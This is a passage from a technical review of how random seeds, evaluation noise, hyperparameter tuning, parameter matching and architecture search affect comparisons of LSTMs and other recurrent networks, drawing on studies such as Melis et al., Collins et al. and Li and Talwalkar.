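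Zhou and colleagues measured both terms, mainly for BERT, a transformer, with ten seeds. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a standard test set with varied sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, compared with the 0.18 expected if items varied independently. On HANS, a test set built from templates, it was 1.51 points, compared with an expected 0.10. In their plot of correlations between HANS items, items from the same template formed clear blocks.

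The effect depends on the network as well as on the test. Zhou and colleagues also tested ESIM, an inference system built on LSTMs. After they adjusted for the number of items, its scores varied slightly less on HANS than on MNLI. On another of their special-purpose test sets, its scores varied 4.6 times as much as on MNLI.

### Low variance at chance level

Mueller and colleagues trained their LSTMs with five random initialisations per language. Across all languages and constructions, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.1. For agreement across an object relative clause, where Kuncoro and colleagues had found 0.11, the results were:

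| Language | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Hebrew | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Russian | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The French and Hebrew models look the most consistent, but their accuracy is close to 0.5, the level of guessing. Mueller and colleagues attribute the low variance to this consistently poor performance. German has both the best accuracy and the largest standard deviation.

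This can happen because a model at chance can be reliably right on half of the items and reliably wrong on the other half. The simplified formula, in which $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, assumes that every item is equally uncertain. Marvin and Linzen's templates make this pattern easy to produce because they include every combination of singular and plural nouns. A model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun is right when both nouns have the same number and wrong when they differ, so it scores exactly 0.5 with every seed. Marvin and Linzen's own LSTM averaged 0.50 on this construction, but its accuracy was 0.83 when both nouns were singular and 0.18 when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun.

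A small standard deviation can therefore mean either that all the runs have learned a construction or that none has. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination of nouns would distinguish the two cases.

The English results also show that the standard deviation from one study is a poor guide to the results of another. Marvin and Linzen, Mueller and colleagues, and Kuncoro and colleagues all trained LSTMs on 80 to 90 million words of Wikipedia. Their accuracies on agreement across an object relative clause were 0.50, 0.55 and 0.77, respectively. The gap between the last two is larger than the seed standard deviation in either study. Kuncoro and colleagues used the same corpus and number of hidden units as Marvin and Linzen, and attribute their better perplexity to differences in optimisation and code.

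### Runs that agree on familiar data and scatter on new data

Training data can leave a model's behaviour on some sentences completely undetermined. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) deliberately created this situation by training networks to turn statements such as "The zebra does chuckle" into questions such as "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules fit all the training examples: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move the first auxiliary. The rules give different results only for sentences such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first rule correctly starts the question with "Do" and the second starts it with "Don't". The training data contained no questions of this kind.

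McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each design, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. One design combined attention with a simple recurrent network, an older type without an LSTM's gates. On test sentences like those in training, the median network of this design got essentially every sentence right. The share of the new questions that began with the correct word ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 depending on the seed. Some of these networks had mostly learned one rule, and some the other.

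The LSTMs in the same study leaned heavily towards the wrong rule, with a median first-word accuracy between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the type of attention. A median does not show how much individual runs varied, so the range of 0.17 to 0.90 should not be taken as an estimate for LSTMs.

Longer sequences can expose the same kind of disagreement. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained recurrent networks to keep a running total of digits from 0 to 4, starting again at 0 whenever the total reached 5. The networks saw sequences of up to 40 digits in training. Goo and colleagues then tested them on longer ones, using 1,024 sequences of each length. Their baseline design is not an LSTM: it carries its memory as a set of angles and uses attention over the last few positions. With seven seeds, it gave these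 results:

| Sequence length | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.76% | 0.63 |
| 80 | 69.21% | 22.42 |
| 160 | 33.29% | 16.34 |
| 320 | 22.92% | 5.59 |

At length 80, the seven runs' accuracy ranged from 33% to 87%. If the test sequences succeeded or failed independently, they would contribute a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. The runs had evidently learned different ways of keeping the total, all of which worked up to length 40. At length 320 the spread narrowed again because nearly all the runs had fallen close to the chance level of 20%. Validating on sequences of length 40 would have given little basis for choosing among these runs, since almost all scored near 99%.

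Design changes can reduce this spread. When Goo and colleagues let the top layer attend to the previous 40 positions, the standard deviation at length 80 fell to 6.24 points, with a mean of 74.75%. A second method, applying attention to the updates before they enter the memory, gave a mean of 70.81% and a standard deviation of 8.26 points. The worst seeds improved, but several of the best got worse. Seven seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the result may not carry over to LSTMs. Goo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a plain LSTM generalised on this type of arithmetic.

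### When accuracy is steady and perplexity is not

Accuracy does not always swing between runs. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built 96 artificial languages with different grammars and trained three small transformers on each, changing only the seed. They tested 34 grammatical phenomena with 100 minimal pairs each. The median disagreement between seeds was 0.020, and it was larger where accuracy was low. Three seeds are too few to reveal a rare bad run, but accuracy varied much less here than on Kuncoro's least stable constructions.

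*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of transformers with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly over eight seeds, even when the order of the training data stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. The same models' perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, and so were their scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark that measures accuracy in choosing a plausible continuation of a text. A score's stability therefore depends on the margins and the correlations between items, as well as on whether it counts right and wrong answers.

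Measures of behaviour can also differ in how much they vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points between seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had tried, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the average length of its reasoning was between 132 and 152 words, but the fallback rate ranged from 3% to 41%. The researchers acknowledge that the share of Greek had little room to vary because it was already at its maximum.

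Perplexity can also vary widely between runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five finished with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Someone who picked three of these runs at random would have an 18% chance of missing all three failures and concluding that perplexity barely varied. A standard deviation describes such a split poorly, and the split also affects the choice of statistical test.

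Even when perplexity varies little between seeds, the differences between designs may be just as small, so the choice of seed can decide a comparison between two similar networks. Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, trained small Greek and English language models with three seeds each, and the standard deviations of the loss were mostly between 0.004 and 0.017 nats. Replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones changed the average loss by at most about 0.01 to 0.02 nats. In both languages, the ranking of one such hybrid against the attention-only model reversed between the first seed and the other two. Adding far more stored parameters to the hybrid lowered the loss with every seed, by 0.08 nats in Greek and 0.11 in English.

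### Separating the seed from the luck of the test

A score can also vary without any change in the weights when an agent chooses its actions at random. The number of runs a comparison needs then depends heavily on the score. Reveron-Fonseca measured this in October 2026 with an agent that sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it and has to find and pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid within 32 steps. One version had an LSTM with 32 units, and the other had no memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained both with the same 30 seeds and tested each on the same 64 maps.

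The LSTM agent succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps on average and the memory-free agent on 58.9%. The average gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 20.8 to 29.5. The LSTM agent did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the remaining one.

Using the same seeds for both agents did not reduce the noise in the gap between their scores. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If they were unrelated, the gap would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points, and the confidence interval implies about the same. This is unsurprising, because sharing a seed does not give two different designs the same starting weights.

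To find out where the variation came from, Reveron-Fonseca tested each trained network three more times on the same maps with new random actions. If the same weights produce different outcomes on the same map, the cause is evaluation noise. If a network does better than others across all maps and repetitions, the difference comes from its training seed. Some maps are harder for every network, and some are harder only for particular networks. For a fixed set of maps, the variance of one run's score is

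$$V = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_m n_r},$$

where $n_m$ is the number of maps and $n_r$ the number of evaluations per map. The general difficulty of a map does not appear, because it affects both agents and cancels when they use the same maps.

For the LSTM, evaluation noise had a variance of 0.0778 per episode. Averaging over 64 maps reduces this to 0.0012, a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between runs for the LSTM, 37% for the memory-free agent, and 25% for the gap between the two. Most of the variation in final success therefore came from training, and repeating the evaluation cannot remove it.

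Reveron-Fonseca then calculated how many seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level. The calculation covered two more scores. One was the area under the learning curve, which averages success over all of training. The other was a yes/no measure of whether the agent had "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% on two consecutive checks.

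| Score | Seeds for a 5-point gap | Seeds for a 10-point gap | Seeds for a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 43 | 11 | 3 |
| Area under the learning curve | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Task acquired (yes or no) | 369 | 93 | 24 |

The verdict performs worst because it turns a noisy number into a yes or no, as a minimal pair does. If the noise per episode is the same as on the test maps, chance alone gives each 32-episode check a standard deviation of about 5 points, enough to push a run over or under the 75% line. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdict, and replaying the saved networks with new random actions changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluating each run three times reduces the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46, compared with a drop from 11 to 9 for final success.

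The area under the learning curve appears to need the fewest seeds to detect a 10-point gap, but gaps in area tend to be smaller than gaps in final success because both agents score low early in training. The actual gap was 5.8 points in area and 25.1 in final success. By the same calculation, detecting the gap in area would take six or seven seeds and detecting the gap in success only two, though the calculation relies on a normal approximation that is too optimistic for so few runs. A fair choice between scores has to consider both how noisy each score is and how large an effect it is likely to show.

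Claims about new maps require testing on more maps. To estimate the average gap to within 5 points, Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds for a claim about only these 64 maps, but 178 for a claim about all maps of this kind. No number of seeds would estimate the memory-free agent's own success rate on new maps that precisely, because sampling only 64 maps already leaves too much uncertainty.

### A reproducible gap with the wrong explanation

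The LSTM agent's 25-point advantage with almost every seed may not come from remembering what it has seen, because the agent was also 3.9 times larger and could use its memory to count steps. The step count matters in this task because each episode ends after 32 steps and the reward for success falls with every step, so an agent without it cannot accurately estimate how much a situation is still worth.

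Reveron-Fonseca tested these explanations with new seeds, longer training and 64 maps that none of the agents had seen. Some agents received the current time step as an extra input.

| Agent | Weights | Time step given | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | No | 95.0% |
| Large memory-free network | 11,399 | Yes | 91.7% |
| Large memory-free network | 11,401 | No | 65.1% |
| Small memory-free network | 2,951 | Yes | 90.7% |
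| Small memory-free network | 2,919 | No | 61.9% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 11,495 | Yes | 91.5% |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 11,367 | No | 67.0% |

Making the memory-free network larger added about 3 points, and giving the larger network the time step added about 27. On the ten seeds that all of these agents shared, the gap between the small memory-free network and the LSTM was 34 points. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 9% of that gap to size, 78% to having the time step and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does. The LSTM did rely on its memory, since its performance fell 28 points when the memory was erased at every step, but supplying the time step restored 24 of those points. A linear model could also predict the time step from the trained LSTM's output with fair accuracy ($R^2 = 0.84$).

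More seeds would not have revealed any of this. They make the estimate of a gap more precise, but if two agents differ in size, memory and knowledge of the time, the gap still combines the effects of all three. Separating those effects required new control agents, and 10 to 20 seeds for each were enough.

The breakdown applies to one small task and one training algorithm. Reveron-Fonseca planned the comparison between the LSTM and the large network with the time step in advance, and found a gap of 3.3 points (interval 0.9 to 6.0). Reveron-Fonseca added the large network without the time step after seeing some of the results, and added the small network and the erased LSTM with the time step later still. Reveron-Fonseca did not test a version of the task in which the reward ignores time, where memory of the surroundings might account for more of the gap.

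## How cell size and tuning change the ranking of models

Hyperparameters can change a score much more than the seed does, and a setting that suits one design may hurt another. A ranking measured at one group of settings can therefore reverse at another. Running more seeds will not reveal this, because every run uses the same settings. A fair comparison needs good settings for each design, found with similar effort, and a rule for how large each network may be.

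### Which settings matter most

Greff and colleagues ran 5,400 training trials, which took about 15 years of processor time. They tested the standard LSTM and eight variants, each with one change to the cell, on three tasks: labelling speech sounds, reading handwriting from pen movements, and predicting the next notes in Bach chorales. They tried 200 random configurations for every combination of cell and task. Cell size ranged from 20 to 200 units, and the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.01. They also varied momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next, and the amount of random noise added to the inputs.

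They then measured how much of the variance in test scores came from each setting. They used fANOVA, which fits 100 regression trees to predict the score from the settings. Averaging the predictions over all settings but one gives the effect of that setting, and the variance that single settings don't explain comes from their interactions. The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variance on every task. Cell size came second and input noise third, while momentum explained less than 1%. Interactions together explained between 5% and 20%.

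Good learning rates spanned up to a factor of 100, and changing the cell size did not shift that range. Greff and colleagues concluded that a researcher can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it for a large one. Larger networks scored better, with diminishing returns.

These shares of variance depend on the ranges searched. The learning rate varied by a factor of 10,000, which included values far too low to train well, while cell size varied only by a factor of ten. If the search had covered only sensible learning rates, cell size would have had a larger share.

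Greff and colleagues tuned each cell separately and found that none of the eight variants significantly beat the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate, or the tanh applied to the memory before output, made results significantly worse on all three tasks. The researchers compared only the 20 configurations with the best validation scores out of each 200, so that very poor settings would not affect the result.

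Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, trained more than 50,000 networks on the five tagging tasks described earlier. Trying every combination of their 11 settings would have taken over six million networks per task, so they drew a random configuration, trained it with each option for the setting under study, and recorded the differences in score. Repeating this for many configurations cancels out most of the seed noise. For named entity recognition, they tested each of the choices below on 65 to 207 configurations, except cell size, which they studied by another method.

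| Choice | Comparison | Median loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent instead of Nadam | 5.38 |
| Ready-made word vectors | Worst set instead of best | 1.17 |
| Batch size | 1 sentence instead of 32 | 1.11 |
| Dropout | None instead of variational | 0.79 |
| Layers (same total units) | One instead of two | 0.53 |
| Limit on gradient size | None instead of a limit of 1 | 0.44 |
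| Cell size | 25 units away from the best size | 0.06 |
| Software | TensorFlow instead of Theano | 0.01 |

Nadam is a variant of the Adam optimiser. Variational dropout uses one random mask for all the words in a sentence, whereas ordinary dropout draws a new mask for each word. Variational dropout also applies to the connections that carry the LSTM's output to the next step.

The other settings also mattered more with some optimisers than with others. Across the random configurations, F1 on names had a standard deviation of 0.91 points with Nadam and 13.28 points with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent often failed to converge, even though Reimers and Gurevych had tuned its learning rate by hand. Comparing two designs trained with plain gradient descent at the same learning rate may therefore mostly show which design tolerates that rate.

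Reimers and Gurevych fitted a parabola, $p(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$, to the scores of networks with different numbers of units $x$, and took its peak as the best size. For two-layer networks that recognize names, the peak was at 96 units in each direction. Moving 25 units away lowered the predicted F1 by 0.06 points. This drop grows with the square of the distance, so moving 50 units away would lower it by 0.24 points.

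Seed noise on this task has a standard deviation of about 0.40 points, so a network of the best size would beat one 25 units larger or smaller in only about 54% of single-run comparisons. Someone who trains one network at each of several similar sizes and keeps the best scorer is therefore mostly selecting a lucky seed.

Reimers and Gurevych studied one setting at a time and warn that the best options for each setting may not work best together. For example, the best size for chunking was 174 units with one layer but 106 with two.

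### Cell size in language models

These taggers start from word vectors that already encode much of the information they need about words. A language model usually has to learn everything from its training text, so its size might matter more. *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) tested this with 125 two-layer LSTMs, five for each combination of five cell sizes (100 to 1,600 units) and five amounts of Wikipedia text (2 million to 80 million words). It scored the networks on Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences, with very common verbs such as "is" and "has" so that even the smallest training sets would include them.

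Accuracy rose up to 400 units and then leveled off. Van Schijndel and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if two groups differ than if they do not. The factor was 769 from 100 to 200 units and 64 from 200 to 400. It was only 0.2 from 400 to 800 units and 0.1 from 800 to 1,600, so the data were five and ten times more probable, respectively, if size made no difference.

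In these networks, each word vector has as many dimensions as the cell has units, so widening the cell also enlarges the table of word vectors. With a vocabulary of 28,438 words, a network with 400 units has about 14 million weights and one with 1,600 units has about 86 million. The larger network has six times as many weights, but its average accuracy was not detectably higher.

This average obscures an interaction between layer size and the amount of training text. More text improved agreement across object relative clauses ("the movie that the guards like has drama") only in the networks with larger layers. Neither larger layers nor more text helped much on other sentences, such as those where a relative clause separates a word like "himself" from its noun. Accuracy on those stayed between 61% and 76% at every layer size and with every amount of text.

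The five networks in each group differed in both training text and seed, so the spread within a group includes variance from both. Van Schijndel and colleagues also report no perplexities, so their experiment doesn't show whether perplexity kept improving after accuracy on grammar levelled off.

With very little text, a smaller network may even be better. In *Characterizing the hyper-parameter space of LSTM language models for mixed context*, Akinwande and Remy (2017) trained the AWD-LSTM, a three-layer language model with several kinds of dropout, on tweets from Kenya and Nigeria that mix English with Swahili or are written in pidgin. The two training sets had only 13,185 and 27,855 words. They tried 84 configurations close to the published settings on each set. The smallest cell size they tested, 950 units, gave the lowest perplexity on both, and shallower networks also did better, though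 the published values were not significantly worse.

The best configurations lowered perplexity by about 1.5%, from 851 to 840 on the Kenyan tweets and from 490 to 482 on the Nigerian ones. This probably overstates the improvement, because Akinwande and Remy used the test perplexity to guide the search. They also explored only a small region, and a layer of 950 units is still very large for 13,000 words of text.

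### Holding the number of weights equal

Two networks with the same number of units can have different numbers of weights. A plain recurrent layer with 650 inputs and 650 units has no gates and 845,650 weights, a quarter as many as an LSTM layer of the same width. It would need about 1,542 units to match the LSTM's total.

*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) provides evidence for matching models by number of weights instead of number of units. It compares plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and three other cells. For each cell, depth, size and task, an automatic tuner tried hundreds to thousands of configurations, with a full training run for each.

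They first measured capacity, meaning how much information about a task a network can store. The network had to memorise random yes/no labels for random inputs, so there was no pattern to exploit. If it learns $b$ labels and gets a fraction $p$ of them right, the information stored is

$$I = b\,[\,1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,] \text{ bits.}$$

A network stores one bit per label if it gets every label right, 0.53 bits if it gets 90% right, and nothing if it guesses. The tuner also chose the number of labels to maximize $I$.

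Every type of cell stored between three and six bits per weight, with an average of about five in the larger networks. The plain network stored slightly more than the LSTM. All the cells performed almost equally at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text when they had the same number of weights. When Collins and colleagues plotted the same results against the number of units, the cells with more gates appeared better, because each of their units has more weights.

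The cells differed much more in how easily they trained. On two hard tasks, counting open brackets in several streams at once and adding large numbers written as text, plain networks needed far more tuning than gated ones. One-layer plain networks eventually solved both tasks, but their best loss on the addition task was still falling after more than 2,400 configurations. When Collins and colleagues picked settings at random for the bracket task, training diverged in 21.5% of runs with a one-layer plain network and 12.0% of runs with an LSTM.

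"Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks" concluded that differences in trainability, more than capacity, explain many published rankings of recurrent networks. If so, the ranking depends on the tuning budget, because a short search favours designs that train easily and the others catch up as the search gets longer. Das and colleagues recently found a similar effect in image networks, where a well-tuned recipe removed the effect of the initial weight scale. Easy training is still an advantage for someone who can run only a few trials.

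Even after a long hyperparameter search, the best score is partly due to luck. Collins and colleagues trained the one-layer networks another 100 times with the best settings for the bracket task. The losses below are in units of 0.0001, and lower is better.

| Cell | Loss found by the tuner | Mean of the reruns | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with a single gate (UGRNN) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 60.6 |
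| GRU | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| LSTM | 8.0 | 20.2 | 8.1 | 145 |
| Plain network | 116 | 821 | 141 | 2,940 |

Collins and colleagues saw no serious deviations from the original results. However, none of the LSTM's 100 reruns matched the loss the tuner had found, and their mean loss was two and a half times as high. The single-gate cell beat the GRU in the tuner's results but did worse than it on average in the reruns. All the losses except the plain network's are very small, so this reversal matters little in practice here, but the same thing could happen with larger differences.

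Greff and colleagues chose not to match the number of weights across cells, because they argued that different cells may use their weights differently and fixing the number can bias the comparison. Instead, they let the hyperparameter search choose a size for each cell, up to 200 units. This measures how well each design can do within the range searched, but it can favor a design simply for having more weights at the upper limit. Matching the weights measures which design makes the best use of a given number of them, but it can force a design away from its best size. A researcher with enough compute can run the comparison at several total weight counts and see whether the ranking holds.

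### Retuning the LSTM against two newer cells

In 2017, Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two designs that had beaten it in published results, giving the models equal numbers of weights and tuning them heavily. The recurrent highway network (RHN) updates a single memory in several steps for each word. An automatic search had selected the other design, the NAS ("neural architecture search") cell, for its performance on the Penn Treebank. On that dataset, the published test perplexities were 64.0 for the NAS cell with 25 million weights, 65.4 for the RHN with 24 million, and 69.0 for an LSTM with 28 million.

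On two word-level datasets, the Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2, Melis and colleagues gave each network either 10 million or 24 million weights, the sizes of Zaremba's medium and large LSTMs. Networks with the same total can still divide their weights differently between the word vectors and the recurrent cell. Suppose a one-layer LSTM has 10 million weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, uses the same vectors for reading and predicting words, and shrinks the cell's output to the length of those vectors. If each vector has 300 numbers, the vocabulary uses 3 million weights and the rest are enough for about 1,150 LSTM units. If each vector has 600 numbers, only about 690 units fit. The best division may differ between designs, so Melis and colleagues tuned it along with the other settings.

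The tuner, Google Vizier, builds a statistical model of how the validation loss depends on the settings and tries the configurations where that model predicts the largest improvement. Besides the division of weights, it searched the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and separate dropout rates for the inputs, the recurrent state and the outputs. For deep LSTMs, it also searched the dropout rate between layers. Tuning even these few settings took thousands of training runs before the results stopped improving.

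The test perplexities were:

| Network | Layers | Penn Treebank, 10M | Penn Treebank, 24M | Wikitext-2, 10M | Wikitext-2, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| LSTM | 2 | 60.8 | 59.6 | 70.7 | 65.9 |
| LSTM | 4 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| RHN | 5 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 1 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| LSTM with Penn Treebank settings | 1 | – | – | 83.2 | 76.3 |

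The best LSTM on the Penn Treebank reached 58.3, ahead of the NAS cell at 59.7 and the RHN at 62.2, which reversed the published order. The other two models also improved on their published scores, but by less than the LSTM did.

Zaremba's large LSTM from 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4, compared with 58.3 for the newer network with the same number of weights. Not all of this 20-point improvement came from tuning, since the newer network also used techniques that the older one lacked. Its perplexity was 63.2 with separate vectors for reading and predicting words, and 64.5 without variational dropout.

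The last row of the table shows the effect of tuning alone. Wikitext-2 is about twice the size of the Penn Treebank and has a larger vocabulary, but earlier researchers had usually reused their Penn Treebank settings on it. With those settings, the one-layer LSTM with 10 million weights scored 83.2, worse than the tuned RHN and the tuned NAS cell. With settings tuned on Wikitext-2, it scored 69.1 and beat both. The ranking also reversed at 24 million weights. A researcher who tuned the RHN or the NAS cell on Wikitext-2 but reused Penn Treebank settings for the LSTM would have reported that the newer design was clearly better.

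The best depth also changed with the dataset. Four layers were best for models with 24 million weights on the Penn Treebank, but one or two layers did better on Wikitext-2 at both model sizes.

The third dataset, enwik8, is Wikipedia text that the networks predict one character at a time. They are scored in average bits per character, and lower is better. The LSTM and the RHN tied at both sizes tested, scoring 1.31 with 27 million weights and 1.30 with 46 million, while the NAS cell scored 1.40 and 1.33. These networks trained for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as long as the RHN in its original paper, where the best version reached 1.27. Equal treatment can therefore still leave every design undertrained, and longer training might separate the LSTM from the RHN.

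### How large a gap is convincing

The best configuration out of thousands of trials may owe its score partly to luck, so Melis and colleagues retrained the best configurations from scratch with different seeds. Perplexity varied by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. With the seed fixed, rounding differences on the graphics processor caused almost as much variation as rounding and new seeds combined. Summers and Dinneen later found the same for image networks.

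Luck helped the tuner only to a limited extent, as the winning runs' validation perplexities were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. The test text is also only a sample, and Melis and colleagues used the gap between validation and test scores to estimate roughly that this source of error contributes 0.12 to 0.3. They concluded that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is statistically robust for models trained this way on these two datasets.

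The threshold of 1.0 perplexity is reasonable but not strict. If 0.4 and 0.5 are standard deviations, two runs of the same recipe would differ by 1.0 or more about 8% of the time on the Penn Treebank and 16% of the time on Wikitext-2. The threshold also applies only at similar perplexities and with similar training. It would be far too small for the tweets, where perplexity was above 480.

By this standard, the LSTM clearly beat the RHN on both word-level datasets. It also clearly beat the NAS cell on Wikitext-2 and on the Penn Treebank with 10 million weights. With 24 million weights on the Penn Treebank, the four-layer LSTM led the NAS cell by 1.4, but the one- and two-layer LSTMs led by only 0.2 and 0.1. Melis and colleagues tested the NAS cell at one depth and the LSTM at three, so the LSTM had more chances to produce a good score.

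Two further results show how much this part of the ranking depends on details. The LSTMs in the table do not use quite the standard cell. They limit the input gate so that it and the forget gate never add up to more than 1:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + \min(1 - f_t,\, i_t) \odot g_t$$

This keeps every number in the memory between −1 and 1. With the standard cell, which has no such limit, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3 instead of 58.3, which put it behind the NAS cell at 59.7. Melis and colleagues describe the LSTM as insensitive to such changes, though they also suggest that deep LSTMs benefit from a bounded memory. The 3.0 difference is three times their threshold. In the one-layer network with 10 million weights, the standard cell did slightly better, scoring 58.9 against 59.6 for the bounded cell.

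The type of dropout can also reverse the order. When Melis and colleagues replaced variational dropout with recurrent dropout, the four-layer LSTM with 24 million weights rose to 62.9 and the RHN fell to 61.0, which put the RHN ahead. With 10 million weights, the LSTM stayed ahead, 60.6 to 63.0.

### Whether the tuning favoured the LSTM

Even with equal tuning effort, a comparison may favor one design because researchers choose which settings to search and over what ranges. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They think it more likely that the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it extensively, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new design. The NAS cell's inventors had also run a grid search and used similar dropout, so that cell had less room to improve too.

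The size of the gains is consistent with this reply. Compared with published networks of similar size, the RHN improved by 3.2 points, the NAS cell by 4.3 and the LSTM by 10.7. Independent work from the same year, where the 24-million-weight AWD-LSTM reached 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, also supports the LSTM's score. That makes it unlikely that the LSTM did well only in Melis's set-up, but it does not show that the RHN was tested fairly. Melis and colleagues tested the RHN at a depth of five, while the published RHN on the Penn Treebank had a depth of ten. Tuning the RHN at several depths would have answered the objection more directly.

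To check that the four-layer LSTM's best settings were not a fluke, they looked at configurations in a region covering roughly 15% to 25% of each setting's range around the best value. The vast majority had perplexities within 3.0 of the best, and results worsened quickly outside that region. A grid with five values for each of six settings should therefore contain a point with a perplexity within 3.0 of the best.

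Melis and colleagues put the size of this grid at $6^5$, "nearly 8000 trials", but five values for each of six settings make $5^6 = 15{,}625$. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials, which is roughly a tenth of the full grid rather than the fifth their figure implies. The tolerance of 3.0 is large compared with the gaps between designs. A coarse grid could place one design near its optimum and another 3 points away, which is enough to reverse the order of the LSTM and the NAS cell.

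### When a program designs the cell

Architecture search also tunes the cell's design, so its results depend on the search's budget and seed as well as on the final training. *DARTS* (2018) introduced a well-known method that builds a network mixing all the candidate operations, each with an adjustable weight. Training alternates between these weights and the network's ordinary ones, and the method then keeps the operation with the largest weight at each point. The resulting recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 55.7 on the Penn Treebank with 23 million weights, well below the 59.4 reported for a random search.

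Li and Talwalkar (2019) examined that baseline in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. In the version of the search they describe, a cell has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from any earlier node or from the cell's input and applies one of four operations, so there are $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. The random search that produced the score of 59.4 had tried eight of them.

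Li and Talwalkar stopped unpromising random cells early, which let them evaluate more than 300 in about the same computing time as DARTS. The best cell reached 56.4, so most of the 3.7-point gap between DARTS and random search came from the baseline's small budget.

They also tried random search with weight sharing, which trains one set of weights shared by all the cells and uses it to score 2,000 random candidates with little compute. The cell they selected this way reached 55.5 after full training from scratch, slightly better than DARTS. When they repeated the whole procedure with other seeds, the result was 56.5. Their own run of DARTS reached 55.9.

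These final scores conceal a larger variation, because both methods run the search four times and keep the best of the four cells. Li and Talwalkar list the validation perplexity of each cell after 300 epochs of training:

| Search | Four trials | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, published | 67.3, 66.3, 63.4, 63.4 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| DARTS, repeated | 64.5, 67.7, 64.0, 67.7 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Random with weight sharing, first run | 66.3, 64.6, 64.1, 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
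| Random with weight sharing, second run | 63.9, 64.8, 66.3, 66.7 | 63.9 | 65.4 |

Both sets of DARTS trials have a standard deviation of about 2.0, five times the 0.4 that Melis and colleagues measured when they retrained a fixed design. The seed of a search affects both which cell the search finds and how well that cell trains. Reporting only the best of four trials leaves this variation out.

Researchers can also pick the wrong cell if they compare cells after short training runs. After 300 epochs, the best cells from the early-stopping search, the repeated DARTS search and the two weight-sharing runs were almost tied, with perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0. After 3,600 epochs, the cell from the second weight-sharing run had dropped from joint second to last, and the DARTS cell had risen from last to second.

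Searching for longer does not necessarily help. In *Stabilizing DARTS with Amended Gradient Estimation on Architectural Parameters*, Bi, Hu and colleagues (2019) extended a DARTS search for image-recognition networks from 50 to 200 epochs. The validation accuracy of the mixed network rose from 88.82% to 91.06%, but the accuracy of the final design after retraining fell from 97.00% to 93.82%. The longer search had filled the design with connections that pass their input along unchanged. They traced the problem to a poor approximation in how DARTS updates the weights of the operations, and a corrected version stayed stable.

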